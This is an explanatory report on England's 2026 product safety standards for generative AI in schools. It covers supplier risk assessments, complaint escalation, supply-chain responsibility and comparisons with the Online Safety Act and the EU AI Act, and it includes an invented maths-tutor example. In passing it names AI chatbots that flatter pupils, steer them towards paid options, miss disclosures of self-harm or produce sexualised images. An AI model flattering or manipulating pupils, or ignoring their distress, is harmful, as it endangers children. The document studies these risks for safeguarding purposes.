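# Accountability for AI products: risk assessment, safety complaints and disclosure of safety decisions

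## The three mechanisms and where they come from

Schools in England can buy tutors, marking tools and lesson planners that run on generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material in response to a request. The Department for Education, the ministry in charge of schools, publishes safety standards for these products. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) has thirteen parts. In the part on governance, the department sets out three expectations of every supplier, meaning the company that sells or provides the finished product:

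- The supplier carries out "a clear risk assessment" for every product, "to assure safety for educational use".
- The supplier has "a formal complaints mechanism" that covers "how safety issues with the software can be escalated and resolved quickly".
- The supplier makes available its "policies and processes governing AI safety decisions".

A risk assessment is a written account of how a product could cause harm, how likely and serious each harm is, and what the supplier does about it. Escalating a complaint means passing it up to someone with the power to change or withdraw the product. A safety decision is a choice about what the product may do, which risks are acceptable, or when the company releases, restricts or withdraws it. The department gives no template for a clear assessment and no number of days for "quickly", and it does not say where a supplier should put its policies. It comes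 closest to naming an audience in its opening lines on governance, where it wants decision-making to be "understandable and accessible to government agencies and users".

These expectations apply to products for both teachers and pupils, whereas the filtering and monitoring standards cover only products that learners use. A lesson planner that only teachers use still needs a risk assessment and a complaints route. Laws in other fields impose similar duties. The Online Safety Act 2023, for example, requires the online services it covers to assess the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children.

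### From expectations to standards

Work on the text began in 2024. The Department for Education's slides, *Generative AI in Education* (2026), list a literature review, expert interviews and a ministerial roundtable with technology companies from that year. The department published the first version, *Generative AI* (2025), on 22 January 2025. It had seven parts and the subtitle "product safety expectations". Later that year, officials consulted the experts and reviewed the literature again, and more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in their schools. The new version, which replaced "expectations" with "standards", came out on 19 January 2026.

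The update added six parts. In two of them the department wants suppliers to state what a product is for and which educational uses it suits. The other four concern what a product may do to the pupil who uses it:

- On cognitive development, the department expects products to hold back a full solution until the learner has made a genuine attempt.
- On emotional and social development, it wants no names or avatars that suggest a person, except in short role-play exercises, and hard time limits that a learner cannot bypass.
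- On mental health, it expects products to detect signs of distress and direct the pupil to human help.
- On manipulation, it rules out flattery and biased wording that steers users towards paid options.

Davies writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of these changes reflect what the pupils said. The post was written for Connected by Data, the organisation behind the report on the discussions. Pupils had raised the idea of a "schools mode", and Davies sees that idea reflected in the new expectation that products withhold final answers by default. Davies also suspects that many tools already in schools would not yet meet the new expectations.

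The department also tightened some of the older parts. In 2025 a supplier could rely on a separate filter that worked on top of its product. Now the filter has to be part of the product. *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, by the law firm Stone King, welcomes this change. The department also dropped a sentence from 2025 that said its expectations focused on outcomes and left the means to suppliers. That sentence would have been hard to reconcile with the new parts, which closely specify a product's behaviour, down to its use of the word "I".

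The department focused its revision on what products do in front of pupils and hardly changed the governance part, which covers how suppliers account for those products. The first expectation now says "every product" instead of "the product", so a supplier with five products can no longer read it as requiring a single assessment. The second now says "quickly" instead of "in a timely fashion", which sounds stricter but is just as hard to measure. The third expectation did not change.

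What suppliers must do in practice is still being worked out. In *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford and the department invite people to send in visual examples of imagined products and conversations for an online resource that will illustrate the standards.

### Guidance, statutory duty and certification

Guidance is advice from a public body, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. A statutory duty is an obligation in legislation, and a court or regulator can enforce it. Certification is a formal statement by an independent assessor that a product meets set criteria, and a government can leave it voluntary or make it compulsory.

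The product safety standards are still guidance despite their change of title. On the landing page for *Generative AI* (2025), the department labels them "Guidance" and limits them to England, because education is devolved. The department's first note on the update gave a different impression by citing legal changes to the Online Safety Act as one reason for the new version, according to govdiff (2026), a site that tracks edits to government web pages. The current note mentions only the four new standards on pupils' development, mental health and manipulation. Stone King stressed that the requirements on compliance with existing law had not changed in substance.

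The department's wording adds to the uncertainty. Several parts of the standards begin with what a product "must" do and then turn to what the department "expects". A junior education minister told Parliament in January that the standards contain the safeguards AI developers "must meet" (Bailey, 2026, *Schools*), but in April she spoke of expectations that products "should meet" (Bailey, 2026, *Primary Education*). The April wording fits the legal position better, because the department names no body to enforce the standards and no penalty for missing them.

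On 3 February 2026, Lord Tarassenko and Baroness Kidron tried to change this in the House of Lords by proposing amendments that would have created a statutory mechanism for assuring that education technology is safe and effective. The minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, declined to support them and pointed to the standards as action already under way (Parallel Parliament, *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, 2026). The children's rights group 5Rights responded in *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* that the continued absence of statutory standards was indefensible. The government has since proposed a certification scheme, and Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that participation may become a legal requirement if uptake is low.

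Schools are under firmer obligations than their suppliers. Recipients of *statutory guidance* must follow it in all but rare cases. Speaking about allergies in the same Lords debate, Baroness Smith said that schools should follow it "unless there are very exceptional reasons". *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), the main safeguarding document for schools and colleges, is statutory guidance, and the department revises it regularly. According to SWGfL's summary for schools, *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, the edition in force since September 2026 refers to the product safety text, under its old title, to explain how filtering and monitoring requirements apply to generative AI.

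That gives the product safety text some weight with schools, but it places no duty on suppliers. The department's training material, *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), likewise advises staff that they "should always follow" the product safety standards. Teachers cannot carry out a supplier's risk assessment or write its complaints procedure, but a school can ask to see both and can decline to buy the product.

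Some of the department's expectations overlap with binding law. Under governance, it lists the right to complain to a supervisory authority about the handling of personal data, and the Children's code, which contains the data protection regulator's rules for online services that children use. Both concern personal data, so neither is much help to a parent who wants to complain about a chatbot that gave a pupil dangerous advice but handled the pupil's data lawfully. The department lists no other legal backing for its complaints expectation.

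### Who answers for a product that several companies made

The answers a classroom chatbot gives pupils usually depend on the work of a model developer, a supplier and the school. The developer trains the underlying AI model, often for general use rather than for schools. The supplier buys access to that model, writes instructions that steer it, adds filters and an interface, and sells the resulting product. The school sets the product up, decides which pupils may use it and names a member of staff to receive its warnings.

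In its one sentence on this chain, the department accepts that companies further up have to meet some of the standards, but says "responsibility for assuring this lies with the suppliers" that work directly with schools. In 2025 it had placed the responsibility with "the systems and tools" themselves, which was odd because a school cannot hold software responsible. Under the 2026 wording, a supplier has to satisfy itself that the model's safeguards work, and be able to show that they do, even if it did not build them.

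The supplier is responsible if its finished tutor flatters a pupil, even though a model's tendency to flatter depends heavily on how its developer trained it. Davies notes that suppliers who build on models tuned towards sycophancy and fast answers may struggle to implement the standards.

The department gives no reason for the rule, but research on AI supply chains suggests one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes what scholars call the "many hands" problem, in which each company takes responsibility only for the components under its direct control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that when companies reuse one another's components, outsiders who want an explanation can hardly find out on their own which company is responsible for which component. A head teacher answering a worried parent is in that position, but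 under the department's rule needs to know only which company sold the school the product. That company may be a customer of the model developer, and so able to ask it questions that a school could not.

The supplier may not know the answers either. Every organisation in the chain can add its own system prompts, which are standing instructions that shape a model's replies. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that those further down the chain are often unaware of them. If a product starts to treat some groups of pupils worse than others, the supplier may be unable to tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's or a combination of the two. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that, more generally, companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and some do not realise that they have created a risk at all.

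A supplier may lack control over a model as well as knowledge of it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) considers firms that buy a model as a service and finds that the buyer is responsible for the system while the provider decides when the underlying model changes. The buyer therefore has to monitor for changes that it neither makes nor sees happen. The department expects suppliers to test new versions or models before release. A supplier can do that when it decides to switch models, but if the developer alters a model without changing its name, the supplier may not know there is anything to test.

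European lawmakers have spread responsibility more widely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act assigns obligations to participants along the supply chain and treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. The revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which does not depend on fault, to the makers of defective components and software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly argues that responsibility should depend on each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, and that the organisation using the system should remain accountable.

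The English rule is simpler for a school, but the European approach puts more of the burden on the companies that can repair a fault. Since the English standards are guidance for suppliers, they give a supplier no right to information from a model developer. The assurances a supplier can give about the model probably depend on its contract and on what the developer chooses to publish.

### What accountability requires

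The department wants products to be "operated with accountability" but does not define the word. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives a standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it has done. The forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result.

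Scholars disagree about whether that last element belongs in the definition. Some think it is enough that the actor reports, justifies itself and submits to debate. Bovens thinks the possibility of sanctions is also necessary, even if nobody ever imposes one, because it distinguishes being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Bovens prefers the broader word "consequences", partly because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still be effective in securing redress. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence. Transparency alone does not amount to accountability, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it.

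Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the scheme fits companies well enough to show what the three mechanisms contribute. A risk assessment supplies the explanation and the justification by setting out which harms the company foresaw and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. It reaches a forum only if someone outside the company reads it. The department expects suppliers to provide sufficient evidence that they meet the standards, but it does not specify whether that evidence must include the assessment.

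A complaints mechanism lets outsiders, such as parents and teachers, describe a particular failure and expect a reply about it, which no general document provides. However, the supplier decides whether a complaint about its own product has merit, and the department mentions no appeal outside the company for safety complaints.

A forum can judge a company against its published policies. If the company has stated in advance what it will do when its chatbot misses a sign of distress, a school can compare that promise with what happened. Without such a statement, the school can object to the outcome but cannot show that the company broke its own rules.

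None of the three mechanisms imposes consequences, as the department provides for no fines, no orders to withdraw a product and no public list of products that fall short. Bovens would not regard this as a fatal flaw, because the forum that examines an actor need not be the one that imposes consequences. Many audit offices expose waste and leave parliament to apply pressure. Similarly, a school could cancel a contract over a bad risk assessment, or a regulator could pursue a complaint that also disclosed a breach of data protection law. The standards depend on others being willing to take such action.

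### Complaints, alerts, incident reports and disclosures

A safety complaint is a report to the supplier from someone outside the company, such as a pupil, parent or teacher, that a product did or could do harm. A safety alert is an automatic warning from the product to a responsible adult, usually about the pupil. The department describes alerts in far more detail than complaints. During setup, the product should require contact details for the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff in charge of child protection. It should confirm those details before activation and send high-risk alerts to that person within an agreed time.

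Suppose a pupil tells a homework chatbot about thoughts of self-harm. If the product works as the department intends, the safeguarding lead receives an alert and goes to find the pupil. If the alert never arrives, or the chatbot replies with harmful advice, the safeguarding lead has grounds to complain to the supplier. A company can have an excellent alert system and no working complaints route, so evidence that it has one doesn't show that it has the other.

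The same failure could lead to two other kinds of report. An incident report goes from a company to a regulator, usually because the law requires the company to report serious events within a set time. A whistleblower's disclosure comes from an employee or another insider, perhaps an engineer who knew the alerts were unreliable and whose managers did nothing. The department's standards cover complaints and alerts, but they include no expectation that suppliers report incidents to a regulator or protect staff who speak out.

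## How an AI product's risks are assessed

The Department for Education expects a clear risk assessment of every product but leaves the method to the supplier. Risk assessment is much older than generative AI, and the usual order of work suits a classroom chatbot well enough:

1. The supplier states what the product is for and who will use it. The Department for Education wants this to include the learners' ages, their subject and any special educational needs. An assessment written with sixth-formers in mind is of little use to a primary school.
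2. The supplier lists the hazards, meaning the ways in which the product could cause harm. A maths tutor might explain fractions wrongly, do the pupil's thinking, describe methods of self-harm or carry on with the algebra when a pupil mentions wanting to die. Foreseeable misuse belongs on the list too, since some pupils will try to talk the tutor out of its rules.
3. It estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. A wrong sum is common and easy to put right, while a missed cry for help is rare and may be irreversible.
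4. It chooses safeguards. Designing a hazard out is usually more reliable than filtering it, and a filter is more reliable than a note asking teachers to be careful.
5. It tests the product with the safeguards switched on, having decided beforehand what counts as a pass.
6. It judges the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
7. A named person with the power to stop the release signs the assessment and so takes responsibility for accepting that risk.
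8. The supplier repeats the work when the model, a feature or the group of users changes, or when a complaint exposes a hazard that nobody had listed.

Most of an AI product's risk assessment is common sense and paperwork. Estimating likelihood and judging residual risk are harder because they need numbers that a supplier may never have worked out.

### An invented example: a maths tutor

Suppose a supplier sells a maths tutor to schools with a total of 20,000 pupils. Each pupil has 3 chats a week for the 38 weeks of the school year, which makes 2.28 million chats a year. If 1 chat in 5,000 contains a disclosure of self-harm, the tutor would receive 456 disclosures a year, an average of 12 per school week, although no school bought it for emotional support.

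The supplier wants to know how often the tutor would mishandle a disclosure, whether by missing it, failing to send an alert or replying badly. It writes 300 test conversations that contain disclosures, and the tutor handles all of them correctly. That is encouraging, but a tutor that failed on one in every 1,000 disclosures would still pass all 300 tests about three times in four.

When no test fails, statisticians can use the *rule of three* to estimate an upper bound on the true failure rate. If that rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, which is very close to 3 divided by n. For 300 tests the bound is about 1%. One per cent of 456 disclosures a year is 4.56, so a product that passes all 300 tests could still mishandle up to about 5 disclosures a year. To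 show a rate below 0.1%, the supplier would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

| Tests | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Mishandled disclosures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | about 5 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | about 7 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | about 1 every two years |

These figures hold only if the test conversations resemble what pupils write. A supplier could produce 3,000 tests by changing the names and year groups in 30 scripts, but it would learn little more than it would from the 30 scripts alone. The department's standards call for filtering that handles several languages and common misspellings and works throughout a conversation, so a fair test would include harder cases, such as a pupil who hints at distress in slang forty messages into a lesson on quadratics.

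The disclosure rate is also a guess. If 1 chat in 1,000 contained a disclosure, there would be 2,280 a year, and a 1% failure rate would mean the tutor mishandled about 23 of them. Once pupils are using the tutor, the supplier can count disclosures instead of guessing, which is a good reason to repeat the assessment after the first term.

If the tutor also wrongly flags 1 ordinary chat in 1,000, school staff will receive about 2,280 false alerts a year, five for every real disclosure. A more sensitive detector would catch more disclosures but probably raise more false alerts, until staff stop reading alerts carefully. A supplier that measures only missed disclosures may therefore choose a setting that works badly in schools.

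The supplier has to judge whether five mishandled disclosures a year are acceptable, because this can't be settled by calculation alone. If they are not, it might run more tests, add a second detector, or restrict pupils to typing numbers and symbols. That restriction would remove most of the hazard but also make the product much less appealing. Whichever option the supplier chooses, the person who signs the assessment now knows roughly how much risk they are accepting.

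### Why a model's safety tests are not enough

The model developer's safety tests do not replace the supplier's own risk assessment. The developer tests the model for general use, such as whether it will explain how to make a weapon, and has usually never seen the supplier's instructions, filters or school settings. For example, an alert can fail because a school entered the email address of a safeguarding lead who has since left, and testing the model would not reveal that.

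In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) sort checks by whether they examine the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. They also separate controls, such as record-keeping rules, from tests that measure how a system behaves. In their scheme, comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy is a test of the model. Confirming that a person can take over when the system fails is a control that concerns the company's processes and the final product.

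The maths tutor needs both controls and tests. A written rule that alerts go out within ten minutes is a control. To test it, the supplier could send a dummy disclosure through a real school account and time the alert. The written rule alone is only evidence of good intentions, while a company that has only timed the alert can't be sure anyone will repeat the test next year.

The developer's results can still show the supplier where the model is weak and where to focus its own tests. How much a weakness matters depends on the product. A model that tends to flatter people can do much more damage as a tutor that talks to a lonely twelve-year-old every evening than in a tool that marks multiple-choice papers.

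### Why a DPIA is not enough either

Schools and suppliers are more familiar with another document, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Data protection law requires one before an organisation processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The department lists the DPIA under privacy, separately from the risk assessment it expects under governance. It wants suppliers to carry out a DPIA during development and throughout the tool's life.

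A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) examines what data a product collects, why, who sees it and what could happen to the people concerned. Some safety risks don't involve pupils' data. For example, a lesson planner for teachers may hold no data about pupils and still suggest a dangerous chemistry experiment. A DPIA and a safety risk assessment overlap where harm comes from the use of data, as when a chatbot uses what a pupil has confided to keep the pupil talking, and a careful DPIA for a children's service may well consider wellbeing. But a supplier can complete a DPIA without testing the chatbot's replies. The Children's code recommends user testing as part of a DPIA, but the department says this testing is meant to find out whether children understand how their data is being used.

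The two assessments can also conflict. An AI tutor has to read and log pupils' messages to notice distress, but the department points out that monitoring for harmful content could itself be high-risk processing that requires a DPIA. This logging is a safeguard in the risk assessment but a hazard in the DPIA, so whoever signs off the product should see both documents.

### What three regimes ask for

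The product safety standards, the Online Safety Act and Article 9 of the EU AI Act all call for a risk assessment, but they cover different products and harms.

| | Product safety standards | Online Safety Act | Article 9 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Guidance for England | Law in force across the UK | Law that applies to listed education uses from 2 December 2027 |
| Products | Generative AI products for education | Services on which users share content or search several websites or databases | High-risk AI systems |
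| Harms | Anything that bears on "safety for educational use" | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Method | None given | Four steps, with tables for setting risk levels | A continuous process with listed steps |
| Testing | "Sufficient" | Providers consider how well existing controls work | Against measures and thresholds set in advance |

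The department expects "sufficient" testing with a diverse and realistic range of users. It does not specify a number of tests or an acceptable failure rate, so a supplier that ran 300 tests on its maths tutor and one that ran 3,000 could both say they had met the standard. But the standards' sections on learning, emotional dependence and distress give suppliers a better list of classroom hazards than either of the two laws does.

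Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, offers a method for assessing risk. Providers first identify the kinds of illegal content they need to consider. According to Ofcom's *Your online safety risk assessment*, they then gather evidence and judge the risk of harm from each kind, choose and record safety measures, and report on the assessment and keep it up to date. The first assessments of illegal content were due by 16 March 2025, according to Mondaq's *How to conduct an illegal content risk assessment*.

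Providers judge risk by looking at who uses the service, how it is designed, what its algorithms do and how the company makes money. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* then directs them to tables for assigning a risk level to each of 18 kinds of priority illegal content and to any other relevant illegal content. The level should describe the service with its existing controls, so it measures residual risk from the outset. A provider that overrates its filter will therefore understate its risk.

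### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

A single feature can determine whether the Act covers an AI maths tutor. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Parliament built the Act around services where people share content or search for it. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that some chatbots offer neither, because they draw their answers only from the underlying model.

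If the supplier of the AI tutor adds live web search, it must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the tutor, the risk of content harmful to them. If it removes the search, both duties no longer apply. Adding or removing search doesn't change which pupils use the tutor or how likely it is to respond badly to a pupil's disclosure.

The boundary is also awkward for other chatbots. Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* distinguishes freestanding chatbots from those built into social media or search. It also separates freestanding platforms whose users can create their own chatbots, such as Character.AI, from other freestanding chatbots. Ministers conceded in March that the Act has "an uneven application" to generative AI (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

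A scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok had already exposed the gap. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images that Grok had created. According to the copyright research centre CREATe, Ofcom decided in early February not to investigate xAI, which provides Grok as a standalone application. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten children in the UK now use AI chatbots of some kind, so the gap affects a great many children if they use standalone chatbots much as they use other kinds.

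In April 2026 Parliament gave the Secretary of State the power to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. The power is in a new section 216A, inserted by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It can be used to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, which are the crimes that the Online Safety Act singles out. An "AI service" is any internet service capable of generating AI content, whatever share of its content that makes up, so a homework portal with a small chatbot could count. Ministers may exempt particular kinds of service. Because the regulations would amend an Act of Parliament, both Houses have to approve them in draft.

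The government opened a consultation on using this power on 8 December 2026. It has already decided to close the gap and wants views on how to do so, Reuters reported in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals would create a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. They cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists code generators.

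Once a service is fully in scope, its provider will have to assess the risk that the service produces illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom will be able to fine a provider that fails to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year. Until the regulations take effect, the supplier of a standalone tutor has no duty under the Act to assess risks.

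Even then the duty will be narrower than a school might assume. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) that the new power covers illegal content and conduct but not dangerous but lawful output. The firm's example, material that encourages self-harm, is debatable because the government names such material among the illegal content it wants to tackle. The general point is sound, though, because section 216A lets ministers extend the Act's duties on illegal content to AI services and does not list the duties to assess and reduce content harmful to children.

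The maths tutor's most serious hazard was a pupil's disclosure that it failed to detect. A tutor that continues with the algebra after a disclosure has generated nothing illegal, so it could comply fully with the extended Act and still mishandle all five of those disclosures. Ministers took a separate power this year to restrict children's access to particular online services and features, but restricting access to a chatbot does not make its supplier assess how it treats the children who still use it.

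### Article 9 and the European timetable

Of the three regimes, the EU AI Act has the most demanding rules on testing. *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to run risk management as "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with regular review. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring the system after sale, and adopt measures to address the risks it finds. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Springlex's annotated *Article 9 Risk management system*).

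Providers must test the system before it goes on the market, and the testing may include trials in real-world conditions. Article 9, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires them to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. In the invented example, the supplier might commit to a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence before running any tests. Passing 300 tests out of 300 would then fall short, because it only supports a failure rate below about 1% at that confidence, and the supplier could not decide afterwards that 1% was good enough.

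Under the article, the provider chooses the threshold, which must be appropriate to the system's purpose. Technical standards should eventually narrow that choice, but they are late. Buscemi and colleagues describe companies struggling to turn the Act's abstract duties into checks they can carry out, and attribute part of the difficulty to unfinished standards.

European lawmakers have responded by delaying the duties for high-risk AI. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including those in education, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products covered by Annex I. The delay gives the standards committee time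 to publish the standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act.

Annex III lists four uses of AI in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, college or course, or which one they are assigned to
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results steer a student's learning
- assessing the level of education that a person should receive or will be able to access
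- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The list covers judgements about students, so conversing with them does not by itself make a system high-risk. A maths tutor that assesses what a pupil has understood and chooses the next exercises to match probably counts as high-risk. A homework chatbot that only answers questions probably does not, although pupils may confide in it just as often. Once a system is on the list, its provider has to manage every kind of risk to health and safety. Article 9 would therefore cover how the adaptive tutor handles self-harm, even though the tutor is on the list because it assesses pupils' learning. An English supplier has to follow these rules only if it sells in the EU.

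### Can an assessment be more than a checklist?

Critics of compulsory risk assessment worry that it turns into form-filling. A supplier could copy last year's document, change the name of the product and enter "low" beside every hazard. A purchasing officer would accept the document, and the product would stay the same. A vague duty, such as one to write a "clear" assessment, makes this easy because nobody can show that a one-page document fails to meet it. Some auditors have looked for risk assessments and found none.

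The record of the Online Safety Act gives the critics some support. At a House of Lords hearing on 3 November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report on the first nine months of the duties to protect children, which found that children were meeting about as much harmful material as before (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The services concerned had to assess their risks to children throughout that period. The assessments may not have been at fault, since the safety measures may have been too weak or enforcement too slow, and nine months is a short time. But there is little evidence so far that compulsory assessments quickly make children safer.

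A regulator or a large buyer can require numbers, which makes it harder for a supplier to fill in a checklist without doing the assessment. For the maths tutor, a school trust could ask how many chats the supplier expects in a year, how many of them it thinks will contain a disclosure, how many tests it ran, who wrote them and how many the tutor failed. A supplier that has done the work can answer in a few lines. Otherwise it would have to invent test results, which takes more nerve than rating a risk "low".

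The law firm Wiggin reports that in 2026 Ofcom expects providers to give more weight to the impact of harmful content, particularly to how the size of their user base affects the number of people it reaches. Ofcom also wants providers to have evidence for their view of the impact on children, or else to set risk levels cautiously. A 1% failure rate can affect far more pupils in a product with 20,000 users than in a pilot with 200, and a risk level alone can hide that difference.

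Regulators can also specify what triggers a new assessment. Ofcom's *Risk assessment guidance and risk profiles* covers when providers must review an assessment and when they must carry out a new one, and the Online Safety Act requires a further assessment before any significant change to a service's design or operation. The looser English standards tell developers to review a product's stated purpose when they add a feature, and to test new versions, but do not tell them to revisit the risk assessment in either case.

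A trigger for a new assessment doesn't help if the underlying model changes without announcement. A supplier can guard against this by running the same tests every week and starting a new assessment if the results shift. Once written, the tests take little effort to run. The supplier should add new ones from time to time so that nobody tunes the product to pass the old set.

Counting failures in test conversations is much less useful for harms that build up slowly. The supplier of the maths tutor can count mishandled disclosures, but no set of test conversations will show whether pupils who use the tutor for two years become worse at starting a problem on their own. Somebody has to follow real pupils over time and compare them with others. The department expects suppliers of learner-facing products to have a child-development impact plan with outcome measures and review intervals, and for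 these harms such a plan is probably more useful than another thousand tests.

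## How a safety complaint is raised, escalated and resolved

Even after a careful risk assessment, pupils, parents and teachers will find faults that the company did not expect. The Department for Education expects suppliers to resolve safety complaints "quickly" but does not set out steps or a time limit, so a company that takes two months to answer could still claim to meet the standard.

Suppliers can adapt much of their complaints process from existing practice. Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U code* describes how services on which users share content should handle complaints, and software companies have long handled reports of security flaws. A supplier of a classroom chatbot could combine the two approaches in a process like the one below. The time limits are suggestions for a complaint about possible danger to a child, and no rule in England sets them.

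| Step | Who needs the authority | Suggested time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Any member of support staff, who can open a case | None, as the route is always open |
| Acknowledgement | Support staff | Immediately, by automatic message |
| Sorting by severity | A safety lead with safeguarding training | 4 hours |
| Preserving the transcript | Support staff, who can suspend deletion | 4 hours |
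| Interim restriction | An on-call manager who can switch the product off | Same day |
| Reproducing the fault | An engineer with access to the logs | 2 working days |
| Passing it to the model developer | The manager of the contract with the developer | 1 working day after the evidence points to the model |
| The fix | The person who signed the risk assessment | A target date within 5 working days |
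| The reply | The safety lead | 10 working days, with weekly updates if work continues |
| Appeal | An outside body | Several months in which to appeal |

In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles. This works as long as someone covers for them during holidays and the person who decides on a restriction has no sales target.

### Receiving and sorting complaints

Ofcom's draft code recommends a reporting tool beside each piece of content, no more steps than reasonably necessary, and a way to add supporting information. The wording should suit the youngest person who may use the service without a parent's consent. For a chatbot, this suggests a button beside every reply. However, parents may have no account, and some faults, such as ignoring a pupil's cry for help, may leave no reply to click on. The supplier also needs an email address or telephone number where people can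 describe the problem in their own words.

Ofcom recommends that larger or riskier services likely to be accessed by children explain to users, before they complain, who will see the complaint. A pupil who suspects that the form goes straight to a teacher may well decide not to send it.

The acknowledgement should give an expected date for a decision, list the possible outcomes and state whether the complainant will hear the result. Ofcom recommends all three for larger or riskier services that children are likely to use. A supplier of classroom products should also tell the complainant to contact the school's safeguarding lead or the emergency services if a child may be in danger now, because the supplier can't go and find the pupil itself.

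The safety lead then has to judge how much harm the fault could do and whether it is still happening. The lead can leave an insulting reply to a sixth-former until the morning, but must act immediately on usable instructions for self-harm, even if only one pupil has reported them, because the next pupil who asks may get the same answer.

Some pupils will press the button for fun. Under Ofcom's draft code, a provider may disregard "manifestly unfounded" complaints only if it has a written policy for recognising them. It must also monitor how often it dismisses genuine complaints under the policy, and review the policy every year. Ofcom also recommends that large services with a medium or high risk of fraud keep a dedicated channel for police forces and certain public bodies, and treat their reports as reason to suspect illegal content. A supplier could offer safeguarding leads a similar fast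 channel at little cost, because it already holds the contact details of every school's lead.

### Keeping the transcript and reproducing the fault

Without a transcript, the supplier has only the complainant's memory of what happened. The Department for Education expects learner-facing products to record prompts and responses, but does not expect this of products that only teachers use. A teacher whose lesson planner suggests a dangerous experiment should therefore save a copy of the conversation before closing the window.

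The supplier has to suspend routine deletion of the conversation and record which model, instructions, filters and school settings were in use. Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks for high-risk systems. These logs matter in a dispute because the company holding the evidence is also the subject of the complaint. Many organisations would struggle to preserve this evidence. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and concluded that deployments routinely lack a traceable record of how the system produced an output, and often lack a named person responsible for the output and a defined route to redress.

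The department wants suppliers to store only as much personal information as monitoring and safeguarding require and to restrict access to authorised staff. A hold on deletion should therefore cover only the conversation in question, not a whole class's chats.

Reproducing the fault is harder than in ordinary software because a language model can give different answers to the same message. Suppose a harmful reply appears in 5% of attempts. An engineer who tries ten times has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing it, and would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The supplier should not close a complaint just because a few attempts went well. The system may also have changed since the conversation, so the engineer may be testing a different version from the one the pupil used.

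### Restricting the product before the cause is known

If a complaint describes serious harm and the transcript supports it, the supplier should restrict the product before anyone has reproduced the fault. The on-call manager might block a topic, turn off free-text chat, return to an earlier version or withdraw the product from every school. The manager must be able to act without asking the sales team, or the time limit will have little effect. Buscemi and colleagues' checks include whether a human can take control at any time and whether the system can hand over to a human when it fails. The supplier should practise both to find problems before an emergency, such as only one engineer having the password.

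When a supplier withdraws a product, pupils may lose a revision tool the week before an exam, and schools that relied on its alerts lose those too. A partial restriction is often better, provided the supplier tells schools exactly what has stopped working, so that staff do not wait for alerts that are no longer sent.

### Taking the fault to the model developer

Before blaming the model, the supplier should run the same conversation without its own instructions and filters. If the fault disappears, the supplier probably caused it. If it remains, the supplier needs help from the model's developer, but can often add a filter in the meantime.

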